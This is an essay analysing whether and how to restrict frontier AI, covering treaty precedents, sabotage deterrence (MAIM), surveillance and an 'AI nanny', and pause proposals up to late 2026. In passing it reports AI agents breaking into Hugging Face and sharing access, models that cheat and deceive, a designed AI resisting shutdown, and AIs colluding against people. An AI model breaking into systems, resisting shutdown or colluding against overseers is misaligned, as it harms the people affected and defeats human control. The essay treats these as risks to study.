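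The Baruch Plan shows what happens when the leading country asks its rival to stop first, but not how quickly a restriction decays, because the plan never took effect. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use threats to get a deal both countries can accept. A treaty that froze AI at its present level would leave American companies slightly ahead, and Chinese leaders might well see it as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan.

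The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has done much better than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than half a century later, nine do. The treaty allows five of them to keep their weapons, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. More than 180 other countries promised not to build a bomb, and only North Korea has withdrawn and tested one. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and first tested a bomb in 2006.

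Inspections are only part of the reason nuclear weapons have not spread further. In the 1980s Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme while international inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they learned how big it was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries that could have built a bomb, such as Germany and Japan, had an American promise of protection instead. A bomb also requires kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as it did in 1945. Centrifuges have made uranium easier to enrich, and a Pakistani network sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, but the work still takes a government many years.

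The Biological Weapons Convention has the worst record. It took effect in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, broke it from the start with a secret programme that grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no inside account of the programme's size until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

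It took about fifteen years for a senior insider to come forward, which weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. The case also shows that a government may cheat without expecting a decisive advantage. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the programme who defected in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could prove them wrong.

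The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 has inspectors and a much better record. Its members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and had destroyed them all by July 2023. There have been serious violations, including by Syria, which joined in 2013, handed over a declared stockpile and then used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. But a ban is far easier to keep when its members don't badly want what it forbids, and most armies gave up chemical weapons readily, probably because they had found them of little use against troops with masks and protective suits.

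Human cloning is the extreme example. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of babies, but the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration, and the United States has no federal ban. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Hardly anyone wants a cloned child enough to accept the medical risks and the disgrace, so the restriction held even as cloning became easier. Editing the genes of embryos was more tempting, because it promised to prevent disease. In 2018 a single Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a court sent him to prison for three years.

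This sample is small and biased toward success, because governments seldom sign treaties against things they are determined to have. Yudkowsky made a similar point about political movements, warning that history books concentrate on the few that achieved something. Still, the restrictions that took effect have lasted for decades and most countries have obeyed them, so the record doesn't support the claim that restrictions collapse. But almost every restriction on something valuable has had at least one serious violator.

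How much a violation matters depends on what one violator can do. North Korea's bombs endanger its neighbours, but they have not ended the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions on other countries. If a single hostile superintelligence could destroy humanity, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed the first time a member built one. A violation that only brought a secret project up to the level of existing models would be much less serious, and inspectors might still catch the project before it went further.

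Frontier AI depends on a scarce input that few countries can make, as nuclear weapons do. It also resembles biology in having so many peaceful uses that a forbidden project can look like an ordinary one. It is least like chemical weapons and cloning, because companies and governments badly want it and ordinary people use it every day. In all the earlier cases, people could give up the forbidden thing without losing a product they relied on. MIRI's plan to leave existing models in use would reduce that pressure, but it wouldn't help investors who had paid for the next ones.

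Inspectors would at least have more tools than they had under the biological treaty. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation between the two countries to set out ways for each to check the other's promises. They add that some methods are more developed than others and that finding ones both sides accept will take more research and testing.

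The nuclear comparison is the most encouraging one, but it fails because the requirements for building a dangerous AI fall much faster than those for building a bomb. If the material needed for a bomb had shrunk threefold every year since 1970, the treaty's inspectors would have been looking for less than a gram within a decade. Controlling chips can limit AI the way controlling uranium and plutonium limited nuclear weapons, but only while a dangerous system still needs a great many chips. Keeping that number high depends on restricting research, which is the hardest restriction to enforce.

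## What dangers would enforcement bring?

Governments could make a restriction last longer by enforcing it more strictly, with closer surveillance and a greater readiness to use force. People evade weak controls, as they have the American controls on chips. But enforcement strong enough to prevent evasion would give somebody power over every government and laboratory able to build a dangerous AI, and whoever had that power might abuse it or use it to start a war. When Yudkowsky called for a moratorium in 2023, he wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) takes as its starting point.

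### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way for rival states to restrain one another without much trust. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence. If the rival controlled it, the others could lose their independence, and if the rival lost control, everyone could die. The others would therefore sabotage the project first, and a state that expected this would not start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Attacks would escalate from covert interference with training runs, through open cyberattacks and the bombing of data centres, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

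MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence works through retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike as worth making only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, D is the damage if that fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. If π is 10%, D is 1,000 and I is negligible, the prize has to exceed 9,000. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the loser has nothing left to retaliate with. If the winner's AI turns hostile, it ruins the loser as well, so holding back protects nobody. MAIM is meant to make up for the lack of retaliation by stopping the leader before it wins.

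For that to work, a state has to notice a rival's project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, or might miss a new training method that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though nobody had hidden a giant data centre. Spying is also a provocation, because an agent who can watch a rival's progress can usually steal the work too.

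Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure them. The argument isn't entirely circular, because governments already spy on each other and so start with some information. But they would be acting on that information for years. If each of two rivals had a 1% chance per month of mistaking the other's normal work for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be about 91%. Most alarms would presumably end in a phone call or a small cyberattack, but the arrangement would have to hold through all of them.

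The rivals must also roughly agree on what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with no human researchers. MIRI objects that this comes very late, perhaps only days or weeks before a superintelligence, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. A rival could also easily approach this threshold in small steps. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of recursion may already have begun, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering work on AI.

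Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. This is a fair point about vague threats in general, but they are less useful against something that everyone is already doing gradually. A country can easily avoid attacking a power grid, whereas every leading AI company automates a little more of its research each year as part of its normal business.

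### Could sabotage stop a project without starting a war?

Frontier AI is an easy target in some respects. Hendrycks and Khoja note that data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security and that chip supplies are fragile. MIRI doubts that attacks would do more than slow a project down. Developers could return to an earlier copy of a model if an attack corrupted its training run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's essay mentions, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear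 weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might carry on. They think the threat would still help, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would reveal its intentions. A few months' delay could also let a lagging country catch up, but it would do little to make either country's AI safer unless they used the time to negotiate.

MAIM also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, which conflicts with containment. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists policies for those who want MAIM to work, including stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. If foreign saboteurs can get into a laboratory, thieves can too, and a hostile AI inside it would have more ways out.

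The worst danger is that the country attacked retaliates. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, cite the same American threat of a nuclear response to cyberattacks, but draw the opposite lesson. If China believes the threat, it may risk American dominance rather than attack an American data centre, leaving the American project undeterred. If it doesn't believe the threat, it may attack and unintentionally start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the risk by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and by starting with small attacks that leave time to talk.

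Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The precedent is discouraging, because those efforts escalated from malware around 2010 to bombing in 2025, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Countries that do have them have been treated more gently, and other governments know it. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz notes that North Korea correctly bet nobody would escalate far enough to stop its bomb, and he thinks a superintelligence project would be much harder to recognise than a bomb.

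Fear might start a war even without a real threat. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI power the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win. Some analysts worry that a superintelligence could find every hidden submarine and missile launcher. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence, but a government that believed otherwise might still strike early in a crisis.

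Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it would then mount attacks serious enough to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these personal guesses gives about a 25% chance of a delay of six months or more. That figure doesn't cover whether the standoff would then last for years, which he thinks depends mostly on verification.

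Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, fears that MAIM would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect themselves by dispersing and hardening their data centres and preparing society for AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. This approach would probably make war less likely, but it rests on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country ever gets a sudden decisive lead. It would also make a later restriction harder to enforce, because data centres that can survive an enemy's attack can also survive one by treaty enforcers.

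### The vulnerable world

Deterrence works on governments, which have cities and armies to lose. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what would happen if individuals could cause a catastrophe too. He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

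His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

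To show that people may have been lucky so far, Bostrom imagined that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. If one person in ten million wanted to, that would be about 800 people today, and police who caught 99% of them beforehand would still miss eight. Ordinary policing would fail in such a world because it mostly punishes people afterwards. Bostrom argued that surviving would take preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop almost any of them before they act. He described an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers review whatever it flags.

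Other black balls would tempt governments. If a new weapon made striking first safe and waiting dangerous, even well-policed countries might destroy one another. Bostrom's remedy for these cases was global governance strong enough to make every state comply. Frontier AI belongs mainly to this second kind for now, because only companies and governments can afford to build it. If the cost fell far enough, individuals could build it too, as with the homemade bomb.

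Bostrom said only that it would be unreasonable to be very confident that the hypothesis was false, not that it was true. He also did not recommend building the surveillance state he described. He warned that intense surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control every part of life, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. Even a system that was built but left off would be dangerous, because somebody might later switch it on.

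He also suggested requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use information from surveillance. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann develop a similar idea in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They say that ordinary top-down surveillance tends to lead to abuse, and that having citizens also watch the watchers would check abuse but destroy privacy. They would prefer a network of automatic monitors that reveal nothing unless an agreed tripwire goes off.

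America's National Security Agency once tried something like this with Thinthread, a programme started by William Binney, then a senior official there. It collected data but kept individuals' records encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections. A democratic government chose unlimited surveillance even though it had the technology to limit it. A frightened government might well make the same choice when enforcing a restriction on AI.

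### Why an AI-run tyranny might last

Earlier tyrannies depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to cooperate. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants to watch a country of 16 million. The regime fell that autumn anyway, partly because officials were unwilling to shoot at crowds. AI could monitor every conversation without informants, and armed robots would fire on crowds when ordered. Other tyrannies fell because foreign armies defeated them, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime". A permanent regime of this kind could be among the worst outcomes short of extinction, and some people would consider it worse than extinction.

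Restricting AI might also make tyranny less likely, since a ban on more capable systems would deny a would-be tyrant the best tools. But a restriction that left existing AI in use would leave governments with systems already good enough to read messages and recognise faces. The risk therefore depends less on whether AI is restricted than on how much the enforcers are allowed to monitor and who can dismiss them.

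### The AI nanny

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested having a machine enforce the restriction. His "AI nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to the world's surveillance systems and control of a large force of robots. It would prevent anyone from building a superintelligence until people understood the risks better, and meanwhile help to abolish disease and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly making itself more intelligent, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would also have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

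A machine like this would have no career to advance and couldn't take a bribe. It might also intrude less on people's privacy, if it could recognise a forbidden project without showing anyone the recordings. And its makers would have a better chance of testing it than of testing a superintelligence, because it would be only modestly more intelligent than they are.

But people would have to trust the nanny completely, since nobody could overrule it. Its makers would have to define what counts as a dangerous project and what a majority would oppose, in terms that would hold through two centuries of change, which is most of the alignment problem. The nanny would also have to resist anyone who tried to switch it off in order to build a superintelligence, so its makers would be deliberately creating the resistance to shutdown that makes an unfriendly AI so hard to correct. If they got its goals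 slightly wrong, they would have built the hostile AI they feared and already given it an army. Goertzel posed the idea as a question and took seriously the possibility that the answer was no.

### Many defenders instead of one

Peterson and colleagues, writing for the Foresight Institute, reject both a world government and an AI nanny because each would give all the power to a single authority. A single AI that took over the world, they write, would be "a 'Benevolent Dictator' scenario at best". They think political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and began asking whether there had to be a single ruler. They want many AIs with different owners and different goals to check one another, as companies, courts and governments do now. They add that if people can give one AGI the right goals, they should also be able to prevent it from taking over, and could use the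 same knowledge to spread its abilities among many owners.

The system would run on software that lets each program reach only what it needs. Peterson and colleagues say that most of the techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but that an economy worth trillions of dollars already runs on insecure software. They would develop secure systems alongside the old ones and gradually replace the old ones, as cities make buildings safer against earthquakes when owners renovate. They don't expect a disaster to speed this up, because they think frightened organisations would spend even more on the familiar methods that had just failed.

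A great advantage of decentralised defence is that one failure need not be fatal, and secure software would be worth having whatever happens with AI. The case for it is weakest if one AI gets far ahead of the rest, which Peterson and colleagues consider more likely than a slow, even rise. AIs with different owners might also cooperate against people instead of checking one another. OpenAI's agents shared notes and access during the Hugging Face attack, but this is weak evidence about rival systems because the agents came from one company and had much the same training. Some attacks may also take far fewer resources than any defence, as in Bostrom's hypothetical world of homemade nuclear bombs, where giving everyone the same power would guarantee disaster.

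The proposal could also give countries a reason to strike first. Peterson and colleagues discuss a shared defence against advanced nanotechnology weapons, in which everyone would deploy monitors at the same time. Whichever country was ready first would be tempted to attack before the others caught up, if only for fear that they would do the same. They "see no simple answer to this challenge."

### Watching only the data centres

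A narrower regime might avoid the worst of these dangers. To address the weaknesses of MAIM, MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the data centres that gather them. Satellites and inspectors can detect these, so nobody would have to guess how close a rival is to automating its research. Earlier warning would also leave more time for diplomacy before anyone considered an attack. The drawback is that people would have to wait for some of the benefits of more advanced AI.

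This kind of monitoring would barely affect private life. No ordinary person owns 10,000 specialised chips, so inspectors would have no reason to enter homes or read messages. Nuclear inspectors have worked on similar terms for decades without becoming a world government. Even without mass surveillance, though, the enforcers would have power over a very valuable industry, and a country that refused inspection might be attacked.

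How long this lasts depends on how quickly the hardware requirement falls. Suppose building a dangerous AI in a reasonable time takes a cluster of 100,000 H100s. If that requirement fell threefold each year, a single chip would be enough after ten and a half years, and enforcing the ban would mean knowing what every owner of a powerful computer was doing with it. Reaching that point would take about 44 years if the requirement fell 1.3-fold each year.

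But to enforce a research ban strict enough to slow the fall that much, governments would have to monitor what scientists work on and tell one another. They might therefore have to choose between intruding on tens of thousands of researchers soon and intruding on everyone with a powerful computer later.

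## Is a restriction that may fail still better than none?

A restriction on AI might collapse within a few years, and enforcing it would be dangerous. Those are good reasons to reject it only if people have a better option. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a ban was impossible and that attempting one would do harm. Since 2023 he has demanded one, although he still doesn't expect governments to agree to it.

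### How Yudkowsky came to demand a ban

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave negative ratings to regulation and to relinquishment, Bill Joy's proposal that people give up the most dangerous technologies. He gave a positive rating to "selective support", which means speeding up the technology one prefers. Joy had written that "we" must relinquish AI, and Yudkowsky replied that a humanity united enough to do that could more easily end world hunger. At best, he argued, most countries would adopt a ban while computers kept getting cheaper, bringing AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then small factions, and eventually "a lone hacker in a basement". He thought a ban would also cripple open research on making AI friendly, and that the lead would pass to people less likely to care about friendliness.

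He thought delay was harmful in itself. Cheaper computing makes AI easier to build, but not obviously easier to align, because alignment depends on understanding. He therefore wanted someone to build a friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough. This made sense because he expected that making an AI friendly would add little to the work of building it.

One of his own examples shows how much depended on that expectation. He warned that frightened people might reject a 20% risk of catastrophe in favour of a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The plan's overall risk is 85.5%, so choosing it would be a terrible mistake. But if building AI carefully carries a 95% risk instead of 20%, the plan becomes the better choice, even though its chance of working is still only 5%.

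By 2021 Yudkowsky's estimate had moved far in that direction. In a chat published by MIRI, a participant asked whether his gloom was mainly about technical or social problems, and he answered, "Technical difficulties." He thought that even a few careful projects working together couldn't align an AI well enough to stop the next group, which might be only three months or two years behind. The participant objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that halted all progress in computing and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but that Earth was never going to do that.

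When someone else suggested using public fear to slow the research, he asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" Yet in a preface to the chat, he wrote that it would be better for the world to end a year later than immediately. "Maybe the horse will sing," he added, alluding to a story about a condemned man who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing.

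In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures, including Elon Musk's. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that such a moratorium would be better than none, but he didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In 2021 he had said that even major governments couldn't prevent AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. By 2023 he wanted nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs. He hardly expected them to agree, and wrote that he and his partner would call it a miracle if they did.

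In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), Soares again urged people to act on the warning signs at once.

Yudkowsky has changed his mind much more about how hard alignment is than about how stable bans are. Enforcement is now somewhat easier than he expected in 2001, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that governments can find. But his case for a ban still rests mainly on his estimate of the danger, which many researchers think is far too high. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that if the risk is about 1%, most people would agree that his proposals are deranged, and that at 50% or more everyone would support them.

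### What a temporary restriction could buy

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% without a restriction. Suppose also that a restriction has an even chance of lasting until people know how to align a superintelligence, which would cut the risk to 10%, and that otherwise it collapses into a more reckless race, with a 50% risk. The overall risk with the restriction is then 30%, so it is worth having even though it fails half the time and makes things worse when it does. With these invented numbers, the restriction lowers the risk if its chance of lasting is above 25%. If a collapse raised the risk to 80%, that chance would have to be above about 57%.

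The delay could be substantial if the restriction started early. Suppose that each year developers multiply the computing power of their largest training runs by 4.5, and better methods make each operation three times as useful. Effective computing power would then grow 13.5-fold a year. If a treaty froze the size of training runs, only the threefold growth would remain, and a capability that had been five years away would be almost twelve years away. A capability that had been one year away would be delayed by only 1.4 years, so a late restriction would add little time. AI that speeds up research on methods would shorten both delays.

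Extra time reduces the danger only if alignment catches up with capabilities. If a restriction slowed both equally, people would face the same problem later. Safety researchers would therefore need money, computing power and continued access to powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can cheat, deceive and attack other computers, so researchers can learn much more from them. He is probably right about the experiments, but governments could also have used a pause in 2023 to register chips and negotiate a treaty, whatever the models were capable of.

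People would also need a way to tell when they had solved alignment, or the restriction might end when governments lost patience. A public statement from October 2025, signed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. A scientific consensus can be wrong, but it is a better reason to lift a ban than one company's assurance.

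Yudkowsky doubts that today's researchers can solve the problem even with more time, and hopes that people can use biotechnology to make future researchers more intelligent. A common objection is that more geniuses would also speed up dangerous research. A restriction would partly address this by making that research illegal, but it would have to last for decades, until the future researchers had grown up.

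### The case against a pause

In 2001 Yudkowsky warned that the more computing power people have when they first build AGI, the faster it could become a superintelligence. A temporary pause could increase this danger. Suppose a treaty limits training runs for five years, while each year the number of chips doubles and methods become three times as efficient. When the treaty ends, a developer could use 32 times as many chips 243 times as efficiently, a nearly 7,800-fold increase in effective computing power. Without the treaty, developers would have scaled up in smaller steps and could have learned from the failures at each one.

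If the treaty also froze the number of chips and slowed the improvement in methods to 1.3-fold a year, the increase would be less than fourfold. Governments that chose to end a restriction could also raise the limit gradually, but if it collapsed, nobody could enforce a gradual increase. The danger of a sudden jump is therefore greatest for a restriction that is strict about training, lax about chips and research, and likely to fail.

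Another objection is that a pause would let less careful developers take the lead. Amodei calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Including China in a treaty would partly address this objection, but a treaty can't be enforced against a project that its inspectors don't know about. If the treaty collapsed, a country that had been cheating for years might well be ahead. Other countries could protect themselves by keeping their research teams together and their chips ready for use, though that would also make it easier for them to break the treaty suddenly.

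A pause would also delay benefits that could save lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths, equal to just under 0.4% of the people alive today. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% may doubt that a year could lower it that much, but someone who puts it at 50%, or who gives weight to future generations, should be willing to wait much longer. A pause would lead to fewer additional deaths if people could keep using existing AI for medical research during it.

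### Resilience as an alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather prepare for the spread of dangerous AI than try to prevent it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is brittle. The cost of building a given model keeps falling, so enforcers have to watch more and more people. If a capability leaks anyway, people will have neglected other defences against it. If a few companies supply all the AI, a flaw in one of their models can affect everybody.

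Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. Many of the best defences don't depend on controlling the AI. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. They also favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and wide access to AI so that defenders can use it too.

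Events since then support part of their case. American export controls have leaked badly, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the leading ones. But resilience has also been slow to develop, as the backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source software shows.

The deeper disagreement is about whether society could recover from a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI over decades and stay in control of it, so they expect society to survive its mistakes and learn from them. If they are right, a global restriction would have large downsides and prevent little harm. But if a hostile superintelligence is possible, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to recover, and resilience would help mainly against the weaker systems that came before it.

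Restriction and resilience can also work together, because defences take time to build. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the two approaches conflict over access, because a restriction tries to keep dangerous models away from most people, including many who would use them for defence.

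### Proposals and binding rules in late 2026

No country had banned superintelligence by early December 2026, though lawmakers in at least two had proposed doing so. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere.

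The bill may cover much more than its title suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is close to the usual definition of AGI, which some industry leaders say has already arrived. A court might have to decide whether the law required the destruction of products already on sale.

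Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses and will take control in January, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has resisted calls for more oversight. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports a similar effort in Britain. The MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which seldom becomes law without the government's support.

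Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). His group distrusts companies' promises to police themselves. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. Shortly before, OpenAI had said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had reached the company's highest danger rating for hacking.

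Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reports that at the UN General Assembly in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre wants countries to exclude from their markets any company that can't meet basic safety requirements. A group of large economies could do that without waiting for everyone else, though market exclusion wouldn't stop a secret project.

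Company leaders asked for "pacing", which is less than a ban. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. Altman said AI progress under pacing would still be rapid, but slower than it could be. Amodei's September plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). The other two steps need agreement among companies and among governments. Anthropic has since delayed its next model on its own.

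Critics asked who would set the pace. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but notes that Amodei runs the company winning it. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with the leading laboratories, objected to letting a few of them agree on rules while exempt from competition law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

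Huamani and Chan report that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. From easiest to hardest, they are a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons, testing models before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slowdown or pause in all AI development. He argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." It would also gain less by cheating on a modest limit than on a halt, so the modest limit might last longer. But inspectors would have to find out how much AI was contributing to secret research, which is harder than detecting a large training run.

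The United States and China have not agreed to any such limit. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts thought a slowdown agreement unlikely. The White House did take steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

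Existing rules are much narrower. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the United States requires licences for many exports of advanced chips. The European Union places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but allows them to build the models. MIRI's treaty would ban training at a tenth of that level.
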